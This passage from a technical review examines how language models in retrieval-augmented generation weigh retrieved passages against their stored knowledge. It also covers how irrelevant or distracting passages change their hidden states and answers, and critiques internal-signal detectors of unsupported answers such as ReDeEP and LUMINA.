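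$$\text{CG}=H\big(p(\cdot\mid q)\big)-H\big(p(\cdot\mid q,c)\big),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

Entropy is high when the generator is unsure. In the example, it rises from 0.47 to 0.97 bits, so the gain is −0.50. A negative gain means that the passage has made the generator less confident, and CK-PLUG takes this as a sign of conflict. It then reweights the two sources with one parameter. An adjustment of this kind can take the form

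$$\tilde p(w)\;\propto\;p(w\mid q)^{\lambda}\left(\frac{p(w\mid q,c)}{p(w\mid q)}\right)^{1-\lambda}$$

The first factor represents memory and the second the change due to the passage. "London" keeps its original probability of 0.10 with λ = 1, and gets 0.45 with λ = 0.5 and 0.86 with λ = 0. On Llama 3 8B, Bi and colleagues could use the method to vary memory use, by their measure, between 9.9% and 71.9%. Without the method, it was 42.1%.

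Entropy measures confidence, not disagreement. If the false passage were more persuasive and reversed the probabilities to 0.1 for "Warsaw" and 0.9 for "London", the entropy would be unchanged. The gain would be zero, and CK-PLUG would not detect a conflict even though the answer had changed. It could also flag an irrelevant passage as a conflict if the passage lowered the generator's confidence in its answer.

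Changing the instructions may work better than either method. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, tested this on the step in automated fact-checking where a model splits a text into separate claims. He altered a year in each of 176 biographies of well-known people and gave them to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the instructions invited the model to correct errors, it produced 62 claims that replaced information in the biography with something from memory. Context-aware decoding reduced this to 31. An instruction to use only the passage and a neutral instruction that didn't mention corrections each reduced it to 3. Context-aware decoding also requires running the generator a second time for every token, while changing the instructions adds almost no computation.

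### Is there a general switch?

The best evidence for a general switch is that some controls work beyond the data used to find them. PH3's heads work for relations other than the one used to find them, and the steering vector from *To Copy or Not to Copy* works on two question sets not used to build it. Minder and colleagues' single direction also supports a general switch.

However, successful steering doesn't prove that the model uses such a switch. If a vector stops the model from reading a false answer in the passage, the model has to answer from memory, however it normally chooses. The steering vector from *To Copy or Not to Copy* may do something similar. The paper builds it from relevant and irrelevant sentences, so it may represent whether a sentence is about the subject of the question, which is only one factor in the choice.

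The large effects of wording also don't settle whether the model has a general switch between retrieved text and memory. "Of course" could change the input to such a switch without changing the switch itself. Changes in the components are stronger evidence against a general switch. The heads in GPT-2 have no equally specialised counterparts in Llama 3.1 8B, heads can swap roles as the conflict changes, and the suppression that affects named subjects doesn't affect pictured ones.

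Yen also looked for a common signal of conflict. He trained a probe on ordinary question answering with contradictory passages and applied it to the biography claims. At the last layer, it distinguished remembered years from copied ones with an AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance, but random directions scored anywhere from 0.09 to 0.91. After correction for the number of layers tested, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and not for every way of drawing them. The test used only 170 claims from one model, so it doesn't rule out a common signal, but it shows that a high probe score on a small dataset is poor evidence for one.

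Overall, the evidence favours several mechanisms that depend on the model and the prompt, although some of them can be controlled at a single point. A better test of a general switch would be to find a direction with one wording of the question, keep it fixed, and check whether its value predicts the model's choice with other wordings, longer passages and pictures. If it did, the case for a switch would be much stronger.

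### Real passages and the right choice

In the standard one-sentence prompts, the false statement often repeats the question's wording almost exactly, which makes it easy to match and copy. Real passages vary more in wording, may contradict one another, and may include dates or publishers' names. Experimenters also choose facts that the generator can supply without retrieval, whereas people often use retrieval for facts it can't supply. Hagström and colleagues, cited by Jeripity Venkata, found that results from artificial conflicts don't reliably carry over to real retrieval.

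When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false capital twice instead of once, every Pythia model they tested followed it 85% to 97% of the time. Duplicates are common among retrieved passages, so a widely copied error could have more influence in a real system than in the standard experiment.

Most of these experiments also use a false passage, so a model that follows it gives a wrong answer. In practice, following the passage is often right. Fouilhé and colleagues mention the football World Cup as an example. A model trained before the 2026 final would remember Argentina as champions, while a current article would name Spain. But a model should not follow a passage that is outdated, mistaken or planted by an attacker.

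Steering a model to follow retrieved passages more often helps only if the passages are usually right when they conflict with the model's memory. Suppose that in every conflict either the passage or memory is right, and that the model follows the passage 60% of the time, whichever is right. If the passage is right in 80% of conflicts, the model answers 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% correctly. Steering it to follow the passage 95% of the time raises this to 77%. If the passage is right in only 20% of conflicts, the same steering lowers accuracy from 44% to 23%.

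To choose well between retrieved text and memory, a system needs evidence about which is right. The generator's confidence is poor evidence because it can be highly confident in an outdated fact and just as confident in a false claim from a fluent passage. A passage's date and publisher, or agreement between independent sources, may be more useful, but the standard one-sentence prompts don't include this information.

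## What relevant, distracting and irrelevant passages do inside the model

Unlike passages that contradict the generator's memory, many retrieved passages don't answer the question. Distracting passages resemble the query but don't support the right answer, and irrelevant passages are unrelated to the query. Both can make the generator fail on a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. Distracting passages tend to produce wrong answers, while irrelevant ones often make the generator decline to answer.

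### Wrong answers and refusals

*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the distracting-effect score, which Cuconasu and colleagues used to tell hard distractors from weak ones. Amiraz and colleagues gave seven models (3 to 70 billion parameters) questions from Natural Questions with the right passage, then added one distractor. A weak distractor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points and a hard one by 5.9 to 11.5. Llama 3.3 70B lost the least accuracy, and the three smallest models lost the most.

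One question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". According to the relevant passage, Willie Nelson wrote it for *Honeysuckle Rose*. According to the distractor, many people wrongly believe it first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages, Falcon-3-3B still answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". The distractor scored 1.00 for distraction with Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 with Llama 3.3 70B. Amiraz and colleagues consider distraction a property of the passage because passages rank in much the same order across models. But models with the same ranking can still differ greatly in how often a given passage misleads them.

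Irrelevant passages near the top of the retriever's ranking were more distracting than those further down, and the top ones were even more distracting when a reranker was added. A passage that both models rank highly even though it lacks the answer probably looks very much like one that contains it.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the context sufficient if the passages, taken together, support a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is right. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

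They labelled 115 difficult questions and their passages by hand. The table shows the percentage of right answers, refusals and wrong answers for four models from 2024.

| Model | Sufficient: right / declined / wrong | Insufficient: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
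| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

Better retrieval would not remove all the errors, since every model gave some wrong answers even when the passages were sufficient. The models also often still answered when the passages were insufficient.

The paper's main claim is that leading models answer 35% to 62% of questions correctly with insufficient context, far more than the 10% to 23% in the table. The higher figures come from larger benchmarks labeled by Gemini 1.5 Pro, which agreed with the human labels on 93% of the 115 examples. Those benchmarks include yes-or-no questions, questions about facts the models remember, and questions they can answer by combining one missing fact from a passage with what they remember. The share of correct answers therefore depends heavily on the questions.

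Adding passages also made the models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

Training a model to decline at the right times is difficult. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions from MuSiQue, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where the context was insufficient. Its refusal rate *fell* from 11.8% to 2.2%, perhaps because the other 1,600 examples taught it to answer. They got better results by leaving the generator unchanged and training a small logistic regression to predict its errors from its stated confidence and a label for whether the context was sufficient. They then withheld the answers that were likely to be wrong. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the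 share of given answers that were correct by up to 2% to 10%, depending on the model and dataset, though it made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue.

### The hidden state before the first word

Yeh and Li looked for changes in the hidden state at the last token of the prompt that correspond to these effects on the output. They tested Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B on 200 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA and StrategyQA. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. They counted a question as easy for a model if the model answered it correctly without passages, and as hard otherwise.

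For each question, Contriever retrieved 20 passages from a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, and GPT-5 labelled them as relevant, distracting or neither. For the question of who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967, the relevant passage names Jimi Hendrix, and the distracting one mentions a "showdown" at Monterey Pop but not Hendrix. Random passages come from the results for a different question, in this case a list of film roles that includes Warren Beatty's.

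Principal component analysis (PCA) was used to compare the hidden states by plotting them along the two directions in which they vary most. States with a relevant passage stayed close to those with no passage, while random passages produced the largest shift. One might expect relevant passages to shift the states far more than random ones.

The large shifts coincided with refusals. The table gives the percentages of correct answers and refusals for Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA, before and after instruction tuning.

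| Passage | Easy, base model: right / declined | Easy, tuned: right / declined | Hard, base model: right / declined | Hard, tuned: right / declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4 / 3.4 | 90.4 / 3.1 | 52.5 / 11.9 | 65.2 / 7.0 |
| Distracting | 79.5 / 4.7 | 8.5 / 61.8 | 14.8 / 12.8 | 0.7 / 74.2 |
| Random | 89.4 / 3.8 | 1.7 / 97.6 | 15.6 / 19.0 | 0 / 98.1 |

With a random passage, the base model answered 89.4% of the easy questions correctly, while the tuned model answered only 1.7% correctly. The large shift in the hidden state also mostly disappeared in the base model.

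Gemma is the most extreme of the three models. With random passages, the tuned Llama 4 Scout still answered 38.8% of its easy TriviaQA questions correctly, and Qwen3-Next answered 33.9%. On PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects, all three were right less than 1% of the time. Distracting passages also did more harm on PopQA. When given a distracting passage, the tuned Gemma model wrongly answered 52.7% of the easy PopQA questions, although it had answered the same questions correctly with no passage.

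Yeh and Li conclude that the tuned models detect useless text and switch to a refusal mode, which suppresses knowledge they have. The suppression is clear from the answers. The hidden states add less evidence than they appear to, because the final-layer state at the last prompt token determines the probabilities of the first word. A state that leads to "The document does not mention" has to differ from one that leads to "Jimi Hendrix", so the shift in hidden states may just be another measurement of the refusal.

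The cause may also lie in the instructions. The paper prints the prompts for its judges but not the one that asked the models for answers. If that prompt told the models to answer from the document, the tuned models followed the instruction, while the base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, did not. *In RAG We Trust?* reports that a similar instruction made a model decline every question when the passages were off topic. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a prompt that explicitly allows answers from memory to find out how much of the effect comes from tuning itself.

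Different training can change the habit. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions paired with highly distracting passages, and half of the questions had no relevant passage. When the prompt contained no relevant passage, the model's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 12.8% to 32.0%, compared with 21.0% after training on ordinary search results. The higher accuracy helps someone asking a trivia question, but even a correct answer from memory may be unacceptable where every claim needs a source.

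### A small shift can change the answer

Relevant passages clearly affected the tuned models' answers to hard questions, even though they barely moved the hidden state. Yeh and Li argue from this small movement that such passages mainly confirm information already stored in the model, and that on hard questions they often fail to influence it enough. But the tuned Gemma model answered 65.2% of hard TriviaQA questions correctly with a relevant passage and none with a random one. It had failed all of these questions without a passage. On TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, the three tuned models answered 62% to 81% of their hard questions correctly with a relevant passage.

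A simplified hidden state with two entries shows how this is possible. Suppose the model answers when the first entry is positive and declines when it is negative. The second entry, multiplied by 3, equals the logit of a wrong name minus the logit of the right one.

| Passage | Hidden state | Distance from no passage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 1) | 0 | Wrong name, probability 0.95 |
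| Relevant | (10, −1) | 2 | Right name, probability 0.95 |
| Random | (−10, 0) | About 20 | Refusal |

The relevant passage moves the state a tenth as far as the random one does, but it reverses the answer. A PCA plot of these states would mostly show the first entry, because they vary most there.

The paper's probes support this reading. The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish states with no passage from states with a random passage and, separately, from states with a relevant one. The probes separated both pairs almost perfectly. In the final layer of Gemma on TriviaQA, however, the states lay an average of 0.78 from the dividing boundary in the comparison with random passages and 0.31 in the comparison with relevant ones. Relevant passages therefore change the states less than random passages do.

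Yeh and Li also note that relevant passages sometimes led to more errors than distracting ones. On hard TriviaQA questions, the tuned Gemma model answered 27.8% wrong with a relevant passage and 25.1% wrong with a distracting one. The error rate was lower with distracting passages because the model declined to answer 74.2% of those questions. Of the answers it did give, 70% were right with a relevant passage and 3% with a distracting one.

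The evidence for confirmation on easy questions is mixed too. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly both with and without a relevant passage, and compared the average log-probability of the words in the two answers. Adding the passage significantly raised this average for all three models on TriviaQA and StrategyQA, for one model on PopQA and for none on Natural Questions.

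### From layer to layer

The hidden states separate by passage type in a fairly regular order across the model's layers. In Llama 4 Scout on TriviaQA, the states for all three types overlapped at layer 12. By layer 23, those for random passages had formed a separate group. Those for relevant and distracting passages were still mixed at layer 35 and only partly separate at the final layer. This order makes sense because a list of film roles shares almost no words with a question about a guitar, while distinguishing the two passages about Monterey requires working out whether either one answers the question.

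The early separation of random passages is better evidence of detection than the shift in the final layer, because it appears well before the model produces a word, but it is still only a correlation. To test whether this difference causes the refusal, one could patch a state from the run without a passage into layer 23 of the run with a random passage and check whether the refusal disappears.

The states for prompts with no passage started far from all the others. From about layer 35, the states for prompts with a relevant passage moved towards the no-passage states, and by layer 46 the two groups were close. The same happened in the base models. Yeh and Li infer that the later layers give more weight to the model's memory and weaken the influence of retrieved text.

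This seems to contradict the shortcut claim of Wadhwa and colleagues, that generators with a good passage make minimal use of memory, but the two studies measured different things. Wadhwa and colleagues blocked routes inside the model and recorded the effect on the answer. The other study measured the distance between hidden states, which doesn't show where either state got its content. If a model reads "Hendrix" in a passage in one run and recalls it in another, the two states should be close together because both lead to the same word.

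There is a simpler explanation for the convergence. Early in the model, the state at the last token may reflect the form of the prompt, including whether it contains a passage. Near the end, it mostly reflects the next word, and both prompts call for a short factual answer.

Testing with a false passage distinguishes between these explanations, because memory and the passage then lead to different words. If the later layers generally favoured memory, models should mostly resist such passages. In Jeripity Venkata's test, five recent models usually repeated a false sentence when given just one. He tested mostly different models and didn't examine their layers, but his result is hard to reconcile with later layers generally favouring memory.

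### One good passage among many

Real prompts contain several passages. Yeh and Li shuffled one relevant passage together with three distracting or three random ones. The hidden states stayed close to those produced with the relevant passage alone, so they conclude that a single good passage anchors the model. They also report that accuracy was preserved when the models received all 20 retrieved passages unfiltered, which suggests that systems may not need to filter so aggressively.

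Their figures support this for easy questions, where average accuracy across the three models and four datasets was almost the same with one relevant passage as with all 20. On hard questions, accuracy fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, and the average drop over all twelve was 9 points. The table shows the percentage of hard questions each model answered correctly with one relevant passage and with all 20.

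| Dataset | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65.2 → 61.5 | 62.8 → 43.8 | 64.5 → 68.0 |
| Natural Questions | 62.1 → 53.5 | 64.0 → 57.1 | 66.7 → 52.4 |
| PopQA | 70.5 → 69.1 | 79.8 → 65.4 | 81.0 → 58.5 |
| StrategyQA | 44.3 → 24.2 | 35.3 → 30.4 | 44.0 → 47.9 |

The individual figures are uncertain because the groups are small. Gemma had only 45 hard questions from StrategyQA, and a score of 24.2% fits only one fraction with a denominator of 45 or less, 8 out of 33. The researchers may have left out questions for which the search found nothing relevant. With 33 questions, each is worth 3 points, and the score has a standard error of about 7 points. A fall of 20 points is probably real, but one of 5 could easily be chance.

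StrategyQA is also an awkward test because its questions are yes-or-no, so anything that flips a model's wrong answer makes it correct. Scores can still fall below 50% because refusals don't count as correct.

The results do point in the same direction, though, which matters because hard questions are the main reason to use retrieval. Unless a model has the answer stored in its weights, and so can pick it out among 20 passages or answer without them, it has to determine which passage to rely on.

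This loss didn't reliably show up in the models' hidden states. Adding three distracting passages to the relevant one lowered accuracy on hard StrategyQA questions from 44.3% to 27.9% in Gemma and from 44.0% to 30.7% in Qwen. A probe of the hidden states could distinguish prompts with the distracting passages from those without them with 98% accuracy in Gemma, but only 51% in Qwen, which is about chance.

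### How irrelevant text weakens the right answer

Intervening in the model gives a better idea of how unhelpful text harms its answers. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that GPT-2 XL and four Llama models gave a higher probability to any word that had already appeared in the prompt, even one chosen at random. They call this effect contextual entrainment. The probability often rose 10- to 100-fold, but it started between 0.00001 and 0.001, so a random word rarely became the answer. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. When the researchers switched off the 3% to 10% of attention heads they had linked to entrainment, the output became much like the output without the extra text.

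Raising one word's probability necessarily lowers the others', but a passage can also lower the right answer's logit directly. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use the prompt "The capital of Germany is". Putting "The capital of Germany is Munich" in front lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 2.6. An irrelevant sentence about computers performing mathematical simulations, which mentions no city, lowers it by 2.3.

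They searched five base models for heads that attended to the irrelevant text while contributing less to the right answer. In these "intrusion heads", the irrelevant words promoted related words but barely affected "Berlin" directly. "Berlin" lost support because the question itself contributed less. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so attention to the words about computers leaves less for "Germany". If a head contributes 4 to the logit of "Berlin" with all its attention on the question, and the irrelevant sentence takes 40% of that attention, the contribution falls to 2.4.

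This suggests blocking the heads' attention to the added text instead of switching them off. Write P for what a head adds to the last position from the added text, U for what it adds from everything else, and a for the share of attention that goes to the added text. With the head's inputs held fixed, blocking changes its output by

$$\Delta o=-P+\frac{a}{1-a}\,U$$

The first term removes the irrelevant contribution. The second term returns the freed attention to the rest of the prompt, which raises 2.4 back to 4 in the example.

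Kukreja and colleagues tested this on four base models, using HotpotQA, medical questions and two sets of arithmetic problems, all with irrelevant material added. Blocking about ten heads, or 1% of the total, recovered 48.5% to 63.3% of the lost accuracy. They had selected the heads on a simpler factual task, so fitting the selection to the test doesn't fully explain the result. Blocking 20 heads recovered only 30.5% on average. The larger group included heads that also attend to useful passages.

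In a second intervention, Yeh and Li replaced the entire hidden state at the last position, in one layer, with its value from a run without the irrelevant material. Doing this for every word of the answer recovered an average of 97.6% of the lost accuracy, which supports their focus on the last position. But some of that recovery is expected, because the replacement comes from a run in which the model was usually about to write the right word.

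A passage without the answer can still show the model what kind of answer to give. The related example "The capital of France is Paris" raised the logit of "Berlin" by 1.8. Niu and colleagues saw a similar benefit with the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", which Llama 3.1 8B was inclined to complete with "love" or "football". After a sentence about the main language of Russia, the model's top prediction was "Spanish".

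### Graphs of right and wrong answers

All these experiments add unhelpful text and measure the damage. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead compared the paths by which information reached right and wrong answers. They studied 500 right and 500 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct on each of three datasets: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether the answer was right.

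To trace the paths, they replaced the model's feed-forward layers with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a layer instead of rebuilding its own input. It takes the feed-forward layer's input **x** and predicts the layer's output from a few active features:

$$\mathbf{f}=\text{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_e),\qquad \text{FF}(\mathbf{x})\approx W_d\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

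They then froze every attention weight and normalization factor at its value from the original run. This makes the connections between one layer's features and the next linear, so each later value is a sum of separate contributions. If a feature on the word "Sahel" has an activity of 2 and connects to a later feature with a weight of 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to that feature. Adding up these contributions for each pair of tokens gives the edges of an attribution graph, which shows how information reached the chosen word of the answer.

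The researchers summarized each graph with six measures:

| Measure | In graphs of right answers |
|---|---|
| Longest path along the edges | Longer |
| Average number of edges per node | Higher |
| Density (edges present as a share of those possible) | Higher |
| Groups of three nodes with no edges between them | Fewer |
| Groups of three in which two nodes feed the third | More |
| Highest PageRank (importance of the most central node) | Lower |

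The graphs for right answers were deeper and better connected, and they depended less on a single node. Right answers also drew more on the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, while wrong answers drew more on the early ones. Qwen3 8B showed the same differences in graph structure.

The findings in the table aren't all independent. A graph with n nodes has an average of 2(n − 1) × density edges per node, so in graphs of similar size the second and third measures are the same. Sparse graphs also contain more unconnected groups of three almost by definition. The right and wrong answers also belong to different questions. The researchers balanced the number of each but didn't match them for difficulty or length, and a longer chain of reasoning gives a graph more nodes and more room for long paths. The comparison shows that the graphs differ, but not that a shallow graph causes a wrong answer.

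### Guided by the question or by surface matches

To see how distracting passages contribute to errors, Guo and colleagues built a set of 667 MuSiQue questions whose prompts contained both supporting and unsupporting passages. They divided the tokens into the question, the parts of the answer that match retrieved text, and the parts that the model composed itself. For each layer ℓ, they added up the edge weights a(i → j) from every token i in one region X to every token j in another region Y:

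$$A^{(\ell)}_{X\to Y}=\sum_{i\in X}\sum_{j\in Y}a(i\to j)$$

When the model answered correctly, more of the total ran between the words of the question, especially in layers 0 to 7. When it answered incorrectly, more ran from the question to the parts of the answer that matched a passage. The researchers describe the first pattern as using the question to guide how the model uses evidence. In the second, the model picks up text that superficially matches the question before it has identified what the question requires.

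This account of distraction is plausible and fits the finding that irrelevant text weakens the question's contribution. But the sum grows with the number of tokens in a region, so if wrong answers copy more words from the passages, the total for copied words will be higher regardless of how the model processed the question. Averaging over token pairs would remove this effect.

The researchers also trained a small neural network on the graphs to detect whether an answer is right. This detector learned from 500 graphs per dataset and, on another 500, was on average 11.53% more accurate than a baseline in which Llama judged its own answer by choosing "Yes" or "No", without training or threshold adjustment. That is a weak baseline for a detector trained on hundreds of labelled examples. Comparing the detector with a simple probe trained on the same examples would show whether the graphs are worth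 the considerable effort of building them.

The paper calls the errors "unfaithful", but its labels record only whether the answer was correct. The detector is therefore likely to flag an answer that faithfully repeats a false passage, and to accept a correct answer that the model gave from memory while ignoring the passages.

The most direct test of the theory is an intervention. Guo and colleagues multiplied attention weights in three places, without retraining the model:

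- In the lower layers, they multiplied attention between the words of the question by 1.5.
- In the same layers, they halved attention to the retrieved passages.
- In the higher layers, they multiplied the question's influence on the words the model composes by 1.5.

With the intervention, accuracy on the 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more right answers. One question was which role the singer who performed "May We All" with Florida Georgia Line plays in the film *Country Strong*. The unmodified model gave only the singer's name, Tim McGraw. After the intervention, it named his character, James Canter.

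This is causal evidence that the balance of attention affects accuracy in the direction the theory predicts. However, the researchers tested the change on the same 667 questions they had used to diagnose the problem, and they didn't compare it with rescaling attention at random. If the two scores came from separate samples, the 5.1-point difference would have a standard error of 2.7, so it isn't far beyond chance. They also changed all three settings together, so it's unclear which of them helped. Halving attention to the passages affects supporting and distracting ones alike, so it could do harm when every passage is useful.

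The graphs can't settle these questions, because freezing the attention weights leaves out the step that the intervention changes. They trace the information that flowed under those weights, but they don't show why a head attended to a distracting passage instead of the supporting one beside it.

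## Detecting unsupported answers from the model's internal signals

An answer can be correct but unsupported. If the passages describe only Warsaw's nightlife and the generator adds from memory that Warsaw is Poland's capital, a reader will find no evidence for that claim in the passages. Many papers use "RAG hallucinations" for both unsupported claims like this one and claims that contradict the passages. Guo and colleagues instead used their graph-based detector to look for wrong answers.

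Most detectors of unsupported answers use RAGTruth, a dataset from 2024 in which human annotators marked the unsupported parts of almost 18,000 answers. The answers came from six models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4. The tasks were answering questions, summarizing news and turning structured data into prose.

### Two scores for each token

ReDeEP, which Sun and colleagues developed on RAGTruth, is based on the hypothesis that unsupported answers appear when the generator draws too little on the passages and too much on memory. It gives each token of the answer two scores, one for the passages and one for memory.

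The external context score measures how closely the token resembles the passage text that an attention head is reading. For head h in layer ℓ, the method takes the 10% of passage tokens that receive the most attention from answer token n. It averages their hidden states in the last layer L to get a vector **e**, then computes the cosine similarity between **e** and the answer token's own hidden state:

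$$E_n^{\ell,h}=\frac{\mathbf{e}^\top\mathbf{h}_{L,n}}{\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_{L,n}\rVert}$$

The parametric knowledge score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the logit lens's predictions q just before and just after a feed-forward layer:

$$P_n^{\ell}=\text{JSD}\big(q(\mathbf{h}^{\text{before}}_{\ell,n})\,\big\|\,q(\mathbf{h}^{\text{after}}_{\ell,n})\big)$$

ReDeEP subtracts one from the other, using a chosen set of feed-forward layers F and a chosen set of heads A, and averages the result over the answer:

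$$H_n=\alpha\sum_{\ell\in F}P_n^{\ell}-\beta\sum_{(\ell,h)\in A}E_n^{\ell,h}$$

Suppose there is one head and one layer, both weights are 1, and **e** is (0.8, 0.4). A passage names Ubisoft as a game's publisher but gives no date, and the answer says that Ubisoft published the game in 2014. The lens covers only two candidates for each token.

| Answer token | Hidden state | E | Lens probability before and after | P | H |
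|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubisoft | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.89 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | −0.89 |
| 2014 | (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.15 | −0.30 |

The higher value of H marks "2014" as more likely to be unsupported, whether or not the date is right.

ReDeEP also has a faster version that works with chunks of text. For each chunk of the answer, it finds the passage chunk that receives the most attention from the generator. It then measures the similarity between the two chunks with a separate text-embedding model, whose only input is the text.

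### The evidence from Llama 2

Sun and colleagues examined the scores in Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth's training set. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the external context score was higher on average for supported answers than for unsupported ones. The parametric knowledge score was higher for unsupported answers, especially in the later layers.

It is surprising that 98% of heads showed a difference, because other studies found that only a small share of heads copy from the passages. This is probably because supported answers resemble their passages more closely, so the similarity is higher whichever passage tokens a head selects. The heads with larger differences tended to be "copying heads" (correlation 0.41), which Sun and colleagues identified from the heads' weights as those that raise the probability of the tokens they attend to.

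To test for a causal role, the researchers replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five later feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes affected the model's probability for supported answers more than the same changes to neighbouring heads or layers did. This shows that the chosen components matter for producing supported text, but not that they cause unsupported answers, because a tenfold increase in a layer's output is far outside its normal range and could damage the text in many ways.

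Sun and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge whether the passage text that the heads attended to was relevant to the error in answers with unsupported content. GPT-4o judged it relevant in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the model usually attends to the right text but loses the information before producing the answer, which complicates the idea that it neglects the passages. If so, a low external context score doesn't necessarily mean that the heads attended to the wrong text.

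The parametric knowledge score is meant to measure the use of memory, but it was lower when the model knew the answer and gave a supported response than when it gave an unsupported one. The researchers take this as support for their hypothesis, since a model that knows the answer may still rely on the passage. But the score would also be higher for unsupported answers if they were harder to predict and the model was therefore still changing its prediction in the later layers.

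The chunk version detected unsupported answers in RAGTruth with an AUC of 0.746 for Llama 2 7B, 0.824 for Llama 2 13B and 0.729 for Llama 3 8B. (The AUC is the chance that a random unsupported answer gets a higher score than a random supported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The token version scored 0.733, 0.818 and 0.752. Most of this performance came from the external context score, which reached 0.723, 0.804 and 0.734 in the token version without the parametric knowledge score.

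### Changing the answer while the model writes it

Sun and colleagues also used the scores to intervene. Their method, AARF ("Add Attention Reduce FFN"), computes H for each token during generation. If H exceeds a threshold, AARF strengthens the chosen heads and weakens the chosen feed-forward layers:

$$\text{Attn}^{\ell,h}\leftarrow a\,\text{Attn}^{\ell,h},\qquad \text{FF}^{\ell}\leftarrow b\,\text{FF}^{\ell}$$

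On RAGTruth, a was 5 and b was 0.2. The changes were milder on the other dataset, Dolly, where a was 2 and b was 0.5. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with the original ones and judged AARF's more truthful overall.

This experiment comes closer to testing the hypothesis than the noise experiment, because it measures whether answers become more faithful to the passages. However, the judging was not blind, because the prompt labelled one answer "AARF" and the other "Baseline", so the judge could tell which was supposed to be better. The experiment also changed the heads and the layers together, so it can't show whether both changes helped.

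### LUMINA's objection

One of the two objections that Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) raise to ReDeEP in *LUMINA* is that its heads, layers and weights have to be chosen again for each model and dataset. The settings in Sun and colleagues' appendix support this. For Llama 3 8B, the token version used 30 of the model's 32 feed-forward layers on RAGTruth and only one on Dolly, which makes it hard to see a stable set of "knowledge" layers.

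The other objection is that Sun and colleagues tested whether their scores were related to unsupported answers, but not whether the scores measured the model's use of passages and memory. A score could detect unsupported answers well without measuring what its name suggests.

LUMINA avoids choosing components. To measure the use of passages, it runs the fixed answer once with the retrieved passages and once with random ones, then compares the next-token probabilities P and Q. Its distance measure, maximum mean discrepancy, takes into account how similar the tokens are. With the settings that Yeh and colleagues chose, it simplifies to

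$$E_t=\tfrac12\Big\lVert\sum_v\big(P(v)-Q(v)\big)\,\hat{\mathbf{e}}_v\Big\rVert^2$$

where **ê**ᵥ is the model's embedding of token v, scaled to length 1. Suppose the retrieved passages give "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 and another word 0.1, and the random passages reverse the two. If the other word is unrelated to "Warsaw", with a cosine similarity of 0, the score is 0.64. If it is "London" and the similarity is 0.6, the score is only 0.26. The Jensen-Shannon divergence would be 0.53 bits in both cases. Ignoring a change between synonyms makes sense, but a change from one city to another can make an answer false.

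To measure the use of memory, LUMINA tracks how late the model settles on its prediction. Let r_ℓ be the logit lens's probability for the model's top token at layer ℓ, divided by its final probability and capped at 1. Let H_ℓ be the entropy of the lens's distribution. The "information processing rate" is

$$R=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\ell\,(1-r_\ell)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\ell/H_\ell}$$

If r is 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in the first three layers of a four-layer model, the numerator is 0.9 + 1 + 0 = 1.9. If the prediction settles later, with r at 0, 0 and 0.1, the numerator is 1 + 2 + 2.7 = 5.7. With the same entropies, the rate is three times as high. LUMINA scales the rate down when a token in the answer wasn't the model's top choice, subtracts E with equal weight, and averages the result over the answer's tokens.

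But late changes don't have to come from memory. Kahardipraja and colleagues found that attention heads in the later layers copy the answer from the passage, which would also raise this rate. The rate covers everything that happens between layers, so it is even less specific to memory than ReDeEP's parametric knowledge score, which isolates the feed-forward layers.

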